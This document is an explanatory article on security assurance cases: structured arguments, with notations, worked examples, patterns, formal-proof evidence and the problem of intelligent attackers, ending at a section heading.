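# Security assurance cases: structured arguments that a system is secure

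## What a security assurance case is and how it came from safety engineering

A security assurance case, or security case, is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has stated security properties in a stated context. The system may be a program, an encryption device or a whole service with its staff and buildings. Its developers usually write the case, and those deciding whether to trust the system (a customer, a government evaluator, a regulator) check it for weak steps. The method comes from safety engineering, where operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long had to explain in writing why they believe their installations are safe. Security engineers adopted it in the mid-2000s, largely through the work of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University and safety researchers at the University of York.

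Definitions of a security assurance case differ in strength. *Arguing Security*, the SEI's introduction to the subject (Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock, 2007), describes a case as an argument "demonstrating that some claim about a system holds". *Security Assurance Cases*, a survey of the field (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020), requires only structured argumentation for reasoning about a system's security. The weaker definition is closer to what a case can achieve. *Arguing Security* concedes in a note that a claim may turn out to be false despite everyone's best efforts, and that reviewers decide how convincing a case is.

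### Claims, strategies, context and evidence

An assurance case is built from claims, which are statements that are either true or false. "The tool detected no defects" is a claim, but "run the tool" is not, because it is an instruction. The writer repeatedly breaks one broad claim about the system into narrower subclaims, until evidence can directly support each of the lowest ones. This evidence can be test results, code reviews, analyses, proofs or records. A strategy states how the writer has broken a claim down, for instance by addressing each identified threat separately. Context gives readers what they need to interpret a claim, such as the definition of a term or the document that lists the system's security requirements.

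A writer can put all this into prose, but Goodenough and colleagues say reviewers often find a diagram much easier to follow. Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others at York developed for safety cases in the 1990s, has a separate shape for each part of the argument. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation from the London safety consultancy Adelard. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe Adelard's approach in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*.

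Take an invented example. A company sells software that encrypts laptop disks, and it wants to show that a thief gets nothing out of a stolen machine. A small fragment of its case would look like this in the two notations:

| Content of the fragment | Element in GSN | Element in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| No thief can read the files on a stolen laptop | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| The laptop is off, and the thief has commercial forensic tools | Context (box with rounded sides) | Part of the claim's wording, or a note to it |
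| Argument over the two routes to the files: reading the disk directly and recovering the key | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The disk holds no unencrypted user data | Goal | Claim |
| Nobody can recover the key from the disk without the passphrase | Goal | Claim |
| Forensic examination of ten test disks, with no readable data found | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Expert review of the key-storage code, with no flaw found | Solution (circle) | Evidence |

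The logic is the same in both. If the forensic examination is sound, the disk holds no unencrypted data, and if the code review is sound, the key is out of reach. If both subclaims are true, the thief cannot read the files. A reviewer can challenge each of these steps separately. For example, ten disks may be too few to support the first subclaim. More seriously, a thief may guess a weak passphrase or find it on a note in the laptop bag. Then the top claim would be false even though both subclaims were true. This gap would be much harder to see in a folder of test reports.

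Evidence is not enough by itself. Weinstock and Lipson (2013), in *Evidence of Assurance*, an SEI article first published in 2008, compare a security case to a legal one, where exhibits achieve nothing until someone shows what they prove. In their example, a full fingerprint that matches a suspect with 99% probability is, in isolation, better evidence than a partial print that matches with 85%. But if the partial print comes from the crime scene and the full print from ten miles away, the partial print is much stronger support for the claim that the suspect was at the scene. Nobody can judge a piece of evidence without knowing the claim it is meant to support. Weinstock and Lipson add that individually weak pieces of evidence may be compelling together, though they call measuring their combined strength an open research question.

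The top claim needs careful wording too. Goodenough and colleagues prefer "the system is acceptably secure" to "the system is secure". Hardly any system would withstand every attacker with unlimited money and time, so the unqualified claim is almost impossible to support. Adding "acceptably" lets the writer consider costs, benefits and the risks that the owner has decided to accept. The writer then has to define the word in the context, perhaps by referring to the requirements of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, or by ranking possible breaches by the loss each would cause. Weinstock and Lipson borrow a principle from safety practice here: the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. Much of any dispute is then about the definition. A company that defines acceptability loosely can easily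 support its top claim, so a reviewer has to read the context as critically as the argument.

### Penetration tests, checklists and the Common Criteria

A penetration tester attacks a system with the owner's permission and reports which attacks worked. The report is good evidence that particular attacks failed at a particular time, but poor evidence that no attack will ever succeed, since every tester eventually runs out of time or ideas. Weinstock and Lipson hold that penetration testing alone can never give the high assurance that mission-critical systems need. In a security case, the results support a narrow subclaim, alongside other kinds of evidence.

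A regulator or standards body decides in advance which measures belong on a compliance checklist, and the developer confirms each one. The checklist does not include the reasoning that connects those measures to the security of a particular system, and the people who wrote it may never have worked that reasoning out. Developers can use a security case to argue that they comply with a law such as HIPAA, and their evidence may include a completed checklist, but they must also write down how the evidence supports their claim.

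The closest relative of the security case is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. An evaluator checks a product against a protection profile, a set of security requirements, and the result includes an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a grade for the strength of the assurance. The standard also contains catalogues of requirements that evaluators can reuse across products. Goodenough and colleagues regard the security case as the more general framework. Its writer can include people and processes as well as technology, reuse whole sections of argument rather than catalogue entries, and revise the case as the system changes. The writer can also argue about the evaluation itself, for instance that a check by an independent certifier is worth more than the same check by the vendor. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon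 and Kelly use argument to ask whether the Common Criteria as a whole are suitable for justifying the confidence that people take from them. A certificate at a given EAL can still serve as evidence in a security case, provided the writer says which claim it supports.

### British safety cases and SafSec

Explicit safety cases go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and accidents did much to spread them. Hawkins (2008), in *The Benefits of Assurance Cases*, names the Windscale nuclear accident, the Clapham rail disaster and the loss of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. In his account, these industries had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes, and operators claimed to be safe because they had complied. They lacked a systematic examination of their own installations and a way of communicating it to the regulator. HSJ,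 a British health-management magazine, similarly concludes from the official inquiries that good outcome figures and compliance with prescriptive rules had not been enough.

Britain responded by requiring operators to argue that their systems were safe. Under Def Stan 00-56, a Ministry of Defence standard, a safety case must contain a structured argument that its evidence is enough to show the system is safe. The standard is quoted in a presentation published by the IET (the Institution of Engineering and Technology), which calls the UK approach non-prescriptive. By the late 1990s, explicit safety cases were required for military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power, according to Bishop and Bloomfield in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*. Requiring a safety case did not guarantee good reasoning. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter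 on pitfalls that draws on the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft.

Despotou and Kelly, in *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, define a safety case as a well-reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The SEI's top claim is nearly the same, with "secure" in place of "safe". Despotou and Kelly also point out that a safety case covers one attribute, while the designers of a real system have to trade several against one another. This limitation led people to look beyond safety.

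Defence projects faced this early, because the same equipment may need both a safety case and security accreditation, the formal approval to handle sensitive information. *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice* (Cockram and Lautieri, 2007) describes SafSec, a Ministry of Defence project to develop one methodology for both. In its worked example, aspects of security support the safety argument and safety techniques support the accreditation. This approach is appealing because engineers can use the same evidence twice. In *Security Informed Safety* (2025), the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) working group still found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument, which suggests that progress has been slow.

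### The workshops and the SEI's motive

Meanwhile, specialists from the two fields had begun to meet. At a workshop in Florence in June 2004, they discussed assurance cases in general and decided to continue the work in security. The SEI hosted the next meeting near Washington in June 2005, on how security cases should work. A third, at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, in March 2006, dealt with critical infrastructure, where many parties have to inform one another about risks. The participants concluded that assurance cases looked like a viable way to do this. An International Working Group on Assurance Cases (for Security) formed during this period. Guerra and colleagues (2006), in *International Working Group on Assurance Cases (For Security)*, write that the group started from people's need to know whether critical systems are trustworthy and to be able to review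 and debate how trustworthy they are.

The fourth workshop, held at DSN 2007 in Edinburgh in June, was about measurement. Its call for papers, *Workshop on Assurance Cases for Security* (2007), listed fourteen questions, including what makes an argument compelling, whether people find the right arguments compelling, and whether a well-run assurance case process costs less than existing ones. The organisers knew of no commonly accepted approach, so three years after the Florence workshop the field still had no agreed way to tell a strong security case from one that only reads well.

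The SEI published its guidance anyway, through "Build Security In", a website it developed with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security. The stated aim of the site's *Assurance Cases* pages was to raise awareness. Weinstock and Lipson give a deeper motive. They complain that as software grows more complex, engineers increasingly treat it as a natural phenomenon, to be understood by observation and experiment, although people built it and could examine how. Their main example is counting incidents. A year without a recorded break-in may mean that the system is secure, but it may equally mean that nobody attacked it, or that attackers got in and the owner didn't notice because they kept no proper logs or never read them. When an incident is discovered, the information comes too late for a critical system, because the damage has already happened.

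Safety specialists had met the same problem in hospitals. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns that managers can gain a false sense of safety if they watch outcomes without knowing whether design or luck produced them. Luck is even less reliable in security, because it lasts only until attackers target the system.

Weinstock and Lipson recommend that developers collect evidence as they build, such as requirements, design rationale, test plans and results, and code reviews. With a rough security case at the outset, the team can see which of these to keep and what else to produce. Reconstructing this evidence after deployment is expensive and often impossible. They had support from a US National Research Council committee, which in 2007 called software "guilty until proven innocent" and put the burden of proof on the developer. *Software Assurance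 Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010), an article in the journal of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes up the committee's recommendation after noting that inspection, testing and certification had given mixed results. The economic argument was weaker. Goodenough and colleagues expected security cases to typically pay for themselves through fewer late repairs and fewer breaches, but admitted that the community had not yet gathered hard evidence for this.

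### The York report for CESG

CESG, then the UK's technical authority for information assurance, commissioned Rob Alexander, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of York to find out whether assurance cases could help in security. They delivered *Security Assurance Cases: Motivation and the State of the Art* in March 2011. *Security Assurance Cases* (2011), a set of CESG conference slides, explains why CESG was interested. CESG approved cryptographic products for government use, such as network and disk encryptors and secure mobile devices. Its evaluators relied heavily on reading code by hand, but the products were becoming larger and more complex, and developers varied greatly in how much they cooperated.

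An assurance case was expected to show how analysis, testing, design review and evidence about the development process combine to support one claim. It would help a team divide up the work, concentrate on the critical parts and notice where it lacked the expertise to judge. An evaluator who told a vendor to redo something could justify the demand by pointing to the claim that lacked support. A written argument would also preserve the reasoning behind an evaluation for those who had to revisit it when an upgraded product came back, sometimes years later. This record would be useful because past decisions also act as precedents, a bit like case law, and new evaluators could learn from it how experienced colleagues think.

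These were hopes, as the York team found no public examples of large-scale use of security cases, and CESG mentions small case studies and promising experiments. The report still concluded that applying assurance cases to security was likely to involve "incidental rather than fundamental differences", even though security engineers face opponents who deliberately search for weaknesses. It recommended that CESG experiment with them.

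The report included a small trial on a secure external keyboard and display for a mobile device called the "Redberry". The York team drew attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. The team derived security requirements from the trees and presented the resulting case in GSN. At a one-day workshop, CESG's evaluation community mostly received the idea well, and some evaluators planned to take a course in Adelard's software for drawing such cases. CESG let the evaluators decide whether to adopt the approach. Their favourable reception is little evidence that they would have caught more flaws by using it.

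A later version, *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, appeared at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Bristol in February 2017. In it, Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) also judge that writing a security case appears compatible with typical evaluation processes, so an evaluating body could adopt the method without first rebuilding its procedures. They again list training and corporate memory as benefits, as CESG had in 2011. Six years after the first version, they still wrote that security engineers had not widely adopted assurance cases.

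## How the argument and its evidence are built

### The buffer-overflow example

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The extra data overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can often take control of the program. According to Goodenough and colleagues, attackers had exploited buffer overflows more than any other class of vulnerability, and the SEI's introduction uses them for its worked example.

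The top claim is that the system is acceptably secure. The strategy beneath it follows the stages of software development, with one subclaim each for requirements, design, coding and operation. Testing has no subclaim of its own because test results appear lower in the argument, as evidence. If all four subclaims are true, the top claim is supposed to follow.

That conclusion follows only if every serious weakness starts in one of the four stages and would show up there. It isn't obvious which stage a flaw in a third-party library or a compromised compiler belongs to. Weaknesses can also arise between stages. For example, a designer may leave an administration page without a password because they assume operators will keep it off the public internet, and the operators may put it online because they assume it has a password. Each team acted reasonably given what it believed, and a reviewer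 who checks the four branches separately may well pass them all.

The SEI's diagram develops only the coding branch. Its claim is that the code has no defects that lead to vulnerabilities, and the strategy is to show how the developers prevented such defects and how they looked for any that remained. The example follows one type of defect, buffer overflow, down to the evidence. A complete case would need a branch for every type that matters, and a reason to think the list of types is complete.

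Four things support the claim that the code has no buffer overflows. The programmers had training in avoiding them. Experienced programmers reviewed the code and found none. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, also found none. Testers gave the system invalid inputs, and it rejected or properly handled all of them.

Training is the weakest of the four. Weinstock and Lipson analyse a similar item, a certificate from a secure-coding course held by everyone who worked on a module, using a template with entries for the evidence, its type, the claim it supports, the assumptions and the argument. The certificates count only if the course teaches enough, the certificate reflects learning rather than attendance, the material is current, and the programmers applied it to this module. Even then, the argument shows only that the programmers are competent, and competent programmers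 make mistakes. Weinstock and Lipson say that this evidence alone would not convince any reasonable reviewer.

The code review supports the claim if the reviewers read all of the code, in the version that the company ships, and would have recognised an overflow. The static analysis needs two subclaims, that the tool reported no definite defects and that someone checked each warning and found it to be a false alarm. A clean result is weak evidence if the tool can't recognise some kinds of overflow, and an engineer with hundreds of warnings to clear before a release may be too quick to call them false alarms. The invalid-input tests rely on the assumption that the inputs exercise the code well. If an overflow occurs only when a file name is exactly 256 characters long, thousands of tests with other lengths will miss it.

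Using several methods helps because one may catch what another missed, but how much it helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose that review, static analysis and testing each find 80% of overflows. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of overflows escape all three. If all three miss the same 20%, two of the methods add nothing. The SEI's example contains no claim about whether the misses overlap, although the strength of the whole branch depends on it.

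The evidence also has to be about the right program. Weinstock and Lipson advise developers to record which module and version a test result applies to and when they ran the test, and to have a responsible person sign the record. When one of the methods finds a defect, Goodenough and colleagues want developers to correct the code, record the defect, consider searching other products for it and ask whether the programmers need better training.

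### Turning the example into a pattern

Many systems need an argument about coding defects, so it makes sense to write one that can be reused. A security case pattern is an argument template with blanks for the details of a particular system. The simplest way to make a pattern is to remove the particulars from an existing case. In the SEI's pattern, "Buffer Overflow" becomes "Coding Defect Type X", and the writer repeats the branch for each type of defect.

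The pattern also marks two choices. In the first, the writer must support the claim with at least one of code review, static analysis and invalid-input testing, and may want two or all three if the defect could do serious damage. In the second, the writer must show either that the tool gave no warnings or that an engineer found its warnings to be harmless. A writer who drops an option should explain why, for instance because no existing tool detects that defect, so that reviewers know it wasn't an oversight.

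Goodenough and colleagues hope for shared collections of patterns that improve with use, and suggest that the security record of earlier systems built on a pattern could become evidence. But every case that uses a pattern also inherits its weaknesses. Under the "at least one" rule, a writer can claim that a program has no buffer overflows on the strength of a single code review and still have followed the pattern correctly. Goodenough and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by advising that each pattern come with the conditions under which it applies, its known pitfalls and the situations in which nobody should use it.

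### Required properties and absent vulnerabilities

Weinstock and Lipson distinguish two kinds of security claim. Some claims state that the system has a required property, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. The writer can support these by pointing to the mechanism that provides the property, such as a permission check. Other claims, such as the buffer-overflow claim, state that the design and code have no vulnerabilities that would let an attacker get around those mechanisms.

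One of their colleagues called this way of getting around a defence the "Indiana Jones attack", after the film scene in which a master swordsman shows off his skill and Jones shoots him. The swordsman may have had an excellent defence against swords, but it didn't protect him from a gun. Similarly, a permission check can work exactly as intended while an attacker uses a buffer overflow to run code that never reaches the check.

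Claims that vulnerabilities are absent are harder to support because they cover everything an attacker might do, including things the designers never thought of. *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (Hong Fong and Wheeler, 2018) describes security as a negative property, meaning that the system must never do certain things. Seeing that it didn't do them in one situation is little evidence about all the others. Security is also emergent, because it depends on how the components and their surroundings interact, so no single component can provide it. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), an observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can justify removing one, so a security case will tend to grow.

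The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because confidentiality is also a negative claim, that no unauthorised person ever reads the data. In practice, writers make claims about absent vulnerabilities manageable by limiting each one to a single type of defect in one body of code. They then have to argue that the narrow claims add up to the broad one, and whether they do depends on how the broad claim was split.

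### Splitting by requirements and processes

Hong Fong and Wheeler wrote their pattern for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that works for the Department of Defense. On releasing it, Wheeler explained that people find it hard to start a security case because there are few public examples. Many real cases are confidential. The pattern comes from a public case for the BadgeApp, a web application where open-source projects can earn a badge for good development practice.

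The assurance case's top claim is that the system is adequately secure against moderate threats. One subclaim is that the developers have identified the security requirements and that the system's functions meet them. The other is that the developers have dealt with security in every process of the software life cycle, from design to maintenance. Many of the requirements depend on the same things, such as sound design principles and the absence of common coding errors. Covering these once, under processes, avoids repeating them under each requirement.

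Hong Fong and Wheeler address memory errors much earlier than the SEI's example does. They recommend choosing a memory-safe programming language, which stops ordinary mistakes such as writing past the end of a block of memory from becoming vulnerabilities. Embedded devices often need C or C++, which lack this protection. For those devices, the pattern includes "hardening", measures that would be unnecessary if everything else worked. One such measure is placing parts of a program at random memory addresses so that an attacker can't easily predict where they are. For other coding errors, writers can start from published lists such as the OWASP Top 10 for web applications. Hardening has its own branch of the argument because no such list covers everything.

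The BadgeApp case gives detailed support for a single requirement, that only the owner of an email address and administrators may see it. The supporting text gives a search command for finding the code that uses these addresses, then goes through each way the application could reveal one. The application sends every message to a single user, with copies only to administrators, so addresses can't leak through a shared recipient list. Pages about a user show the address only to that user and administrators. A summary of reminders also shows addresses, but only administrators can open it. The case names automated tests that try to view an address while logged out and while logged in as another user, and confirm that both attempts fail.

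Readers can repeat all of this, so it is much better evidence than a statement that someone checked the code. It still depends on the search finding every relevant line. The command looks for "user" followed later on the same line by ".email", so it would miss a line where a programmer called the same object "owner".

Hong Fong and Wheeler put such details in text and keep the diagrams for the larger structure. Goodenough and colleagues at the SEI advise writers who are in doubt to include too many steps in an argument rather than too few. Hong Fong and Wheeler disagree somewhat, warning that ever smaller steps eventually make a case harder to understand without adding much. They are probably right for a large system with a busy reviewer, provided that the writer doesn't skip the steps most open to dispute.

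When arguing from processes, it is easy to show that a process exists and forget to ask what it achieved. A company can have a procedure for securing its test servers and still have insecure test servers, or a careful hiring process and nobody who knows how to write secure code. The requirements branch of the argument won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

### Splitting by assets

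CASCADE, an approach that researchers developed with Volvo Trucks and Volvo Cars, starts from assets, the things in a system that are worth protecting. The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives the other design goals. The developers wanted to include checks on the quality of the case, divide it into layers and blocks that different people could write at different phases of development, and let engineers reuse arguments instead of repeating them for each lower-level part. They drew on ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard, and illustrate the approach with the standard's headlamp example.

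One asset in that example is the message that switches the headlamp on or off. If an attacker forged it, the light might go out while someone was driving at night. The writer therefore claims that the message keeps its integrity, and breaks this claim down by the threats to it, the routes an attacker could take and the requirements that block each route. Evidence that the engineers met these requirements goes at the bottom of the argument.

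Alongside this argument, the writer makes claims about the case itself, for example that the list of assets is complete or that the evidence for a claim is good enough. This improves on the SEI's example, where reviewers must notice for themselves that the whole argument depends on the four stages covering all the sources of weakness. But a claim of completeness needs evidence too, and the engineers who drew up a list are badly placed to see what is missing. Hong Fong and Wheeler observe that people new to security may struggle to work out which assets most need protection. Splitting the argument by assets also makes it easy to overlook parts that have little value but give access to something valuable, such as a minor sensor on the same internal network as the headlamp.

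The developers evaluated CASCADE by applying it to the headlamp and having security specialists from the industry judge the result. The specialists' approval suggests that the structure suits the way carmakers work. It is much weaker evidence that a CASCADE case would help reviewers find more flaws than another kind of case would.

### Proof as evidence for the memory-error claim

In a footnote, Goodenough and colleagues mention formal methods as another possible support for the buffer-overflow claim. A formal proof uses steps that a computer can check to show that a mathematical model of a program has a stated property. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security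 properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude's task was to turn "no crash so far" into "no crash on any input up to a limit". OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the result at about 180 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Rocq verified. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For each of 239 test entry points, the theorem has this form:

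> The program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

The number of different inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so testers could never try more than a negligible share of them. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the "fine print" of formal proofs, points out that fuzzing supports a claim only if the program in use never reaches a state that it didn't reach during the tests. For any substantial program, this is almost certainly false. The proof doesn't need that assumption, and nobody has to ask whether a reviewer overlooked a line or an engineer dismissed a warning too quickly, at least for the code and inputs that the theorem covers.

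The remaining difficulty is showing that what has been proved about the model holds for the product. Knight (2015) subtitled *The Importance of Security Cases* "Proof Is Good, But Not Enough". Murray and van Oorschot give the example of the row-hammer attack, in which rapid access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. A typical model assumes that a cell changes only when the program writes to it, so the attack can succeed even when the proof is correct. Weinstock and Lipson's template for this kind of evidence has a single assumption, "The formal model matches reality". A security case is a good place to break that assumption into checkable claims.

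Suppose a company builds one of the 123 libraries into a product and wants to claim that no input can cause a memory error there. The proof leaves it with quite a lot to argue:

| What the proof covers | What the company must still argue |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | The product rejects larger inputs before they reach the library |
| The entry points in the fuzz tests | The product uses the library only in ways that these cover, and the product's own code has no memory errors |
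| A single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, with all its library code in one file | The product runs that same program, or another proof covers the one it runs |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | The real hardware and operating system behave like the model |
| In some libraries, code that Claude had corrected | The product contains the corrected version |

The company can easily meet the size limit by adding a check and testing it. Other conditions may force it to change the product, for instance by giving up multithreading. Murray and van Oorschot call such restrictions side effects of a proof and warn that some may be bad for security. The processor is a bigger obstacle because x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V ones, but the evidence available for x86 is improving quickly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal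 Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program. When a proof is about the compiled program, the writer also doesn't have to argue that the compiler is free of bugs.

The code around the library probably deserves the most attention. A developer of verified cryptographic software writes in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade, bugs repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and interface code, while large verified components had none. Developers and users often found these bugs through ordinary review and testing. A case that includes a proof therefore still needs the review and test evidence from the SEI's example, but the company can focus that work on the code the proof doesn't cover.

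A correct proof may also establish too little. A library proven to exit normally on every input can still hand one customer's data to another. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Another part of Anthropic's project shows one way to support that choice. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. The interpreter was then compared with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They gave the same result 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. Because the interpreter was proven to follow the description, these results gave people reason to believe that the description matched Python.

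Reviewers have to understand the theorem as well. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem about seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Few reviewers of security cases have Pierce's training, so the writer has to restate the theorem as a claim they can judge and make its limits clear.

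## How security cases differ from safety cases: the intelligent attacker

A safety case mostly deals with accidents, such as a stuck valve or a misread gauge, while a security case deals with people who look for whatever its writer missed. The objection that this makes the borrowed method unsound combines several claims about attackers. The York report's view that the differences are "incidental" holds up better against some of these claims than others.

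### Two barriers and someone who searches

Suppose a chemical tank has a relief valve and an automatic shutdown system, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Suppose a company passes incoming email through two malware filters, and each misses one malicious file in 1,000. An attacker can buy both filters and test files against them privately. They alter a file until it gets past the first filter, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. They then keep the changes that worked and alter the rest of the file until it gets past the second, which takes about another 1,000. If the second set of changes doesn't undo the first, the attacker needs about 2,000 tries instead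 of a million. Even if they can see only whether a file passed both filters, a million tries at 100 per second take less than three hours. The finished file will then get through every time at any company that uses the same two filters.

Safety engineers already distrust simply multiplying the failure probabilities of the tank's two barriers, because a fire or a careless maintenance team can disable both. A good safety case therefore has to argue that the barriers are independent. People in safety-critical jobs also learn and repeat what works. An operator who discovers that tape will hold a safety switch closed may use it on every shift.

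A security case can therefore keep the structure of the argument but not the failure rates. Instead, the writer needs to claim that nothing an attacker learns or gains at the first barrier helps at the second. Separate passwords and a limit on attempts would support that claim. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes the imbalance behind this problem: defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker has to resolve uncertainty about only one path. Attackers also have incomplete knowledge, which defenders can exploit with decoys, such as a fake server that no legitimate user has reason to open.

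### Probability and ignorance

An engineer can say that a valve sticks once in 1,000 demands because people have counted how often such valves stick. Nobody has comparable counts for an attacker finding a flaw in a new product, so a figure of one in 1,000 for that event would reflect the writer's uncertainty, not an observed frequency. Multiplying several such figures would produce another guess, which readers could mistake for a measurement.

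York answers the charge that safety-case reasoning needs a failure rate for everything by arguing that good safety cases don't give probabilities to software design faults either. Unlike random wear in a valve, a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Safety engineers therefore base their argument on how the developers prevented and looked for mistakes, much as in the SEI's buffer-overflow example.

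Safety engineers can test a shutdown program on demands drawn at random from realistic operating conditions. If the program failed on at least 1 in 1,000 demands, its chance of handling 4,603 without a failure would be at most 0.999^4603, or 1%. Such a result is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is lower. But it is hardly any evidence that the program would withstand an attacker, who will choose conditions that realistic operation never produces.

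A security case can use probabilities when the defender creates the randomness. If a bank assigns a random four-digit PIN and blocks the card after three wrong guesses, a thief who can only guess has a 3 in 10,000 chance, however clever they are. That figure no longer applies if customers can choose their own PINs or if the thief watches the customer type it in. The writer can also often estimate what an attack would cost, which is more useful than a made-up probability, although it changes over time.

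### Threats missing from the list

A writer who shows that a system resists ten identified threats must also show that no other threat matters before concluding that the system is secure. That second claim can be wrong, as in the "Indiana Jones attack", in which a gun defeats an expert swordsman. Weinstock and Lipson trace such failures to wrong or incomplete assumptions about the environment or about what an adversary would be willing to do.

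RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, provided a real example in 2026. Each RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors the number into those primes can forge the owner's signature, so a security case might list factoring as the threat and the length of the key as the defence. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) reports a way to forge signatures without factoring, using far less computing power than earlier attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, apparently covering the same research, says that states could carry out such attacks but that the method is not very practical yet. It applies to "textbook" RSA, the bare formula without the padding that most products add to a message before signing it. A system that uses the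 bare formula could therefore have little protection against forgery even if nobody can factor its key.

The most common response to incomplete lists is to search for known types of vulnerability. Programmers keep making the same mistakes, so this helps to some extent. Goodenough and colleagues accept that later information may overturn a claim supported in this way. When a system with a well-developed case turns out to be insecure, they want its developers to work out why the case's reasoning wasn't enough. The next writer can then use a better list, but only after someone has suffered an attack.

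Hardening can protect against flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a program loads at one of 2^28 possible memory positions, chosen at random, and an exploit works only if the attacker knows which. An attacker with a previously unknown buffer overflow then has about one chance in 268 million per guess. The writer of a security case can claim this protection without listing any overflows. But if another flaw reveals one memory address, the attacker may be able to work out the rest without guessing. Hardening also covers only the kinds of attack it was designed for. Random memory positions don't protect against a bribed administrator, for example.

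Weinstock and Lipson's idea of survivability goes further, calling for claims that a system can recognise an attack and recover from it, as well as resist it. A hospital that can rebuild its records from offline backups may survive a ransomware attack however the attackers got in. Recovery protects services that have to keep running well, but it does much less for secrets, because restoring a backup doesn't make stolen patient records private again.

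### Recording doubts as defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason for doubting a claim, an inference or an item of evidence. In a drone safety example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions holds "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

All three kinds of doubt can arise in the invented laptop-encryption case from earlier. The claim that nobody can recover the key from the disk is false if the laptop writes the key there when it hibernates. The forensic examination is weak evidence if the examiners' tools can't read every part of the disk. The note in the laptop bag casts doubt on the inference to the top claim.

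*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, SEI, 2015) builds a method around such doubts. The writer lists reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate each one, and confidence grows with the share eliminated. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) keeps the usual positive argument and attaches doubts to it. The writer can develop each doubt into a small argument that confirms or refutes it, and this stays in the case for later reviewers. One purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's existing beliefs.

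Listing doubts and removing them improves security cases because reviewers have to look for what is wrong, as an attacker would. But the list may still be incomplete, since someone has to think of each doubt. Counting the doubts removed can also reward companies for listing only trivial ones. A company that lists ten trivial doubts and removes them all scores ten out of ten, while a more candid competitor that lists twelve serious doubts and removes ten scores only ten out of twelve.

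Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation lets developers game audits and project false confidence. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly about assurance cases, and drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters. These include who raised the doubt, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what should trigger another look. They tried their template on two safety case studies but have not yet tested it with users, so its value to reviewers of security cases is unproven. Dykstra similarly cautions that a register of unknowns turns some unknown unknowns into known ones but is itself incomplete.

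### Assumptions that expire

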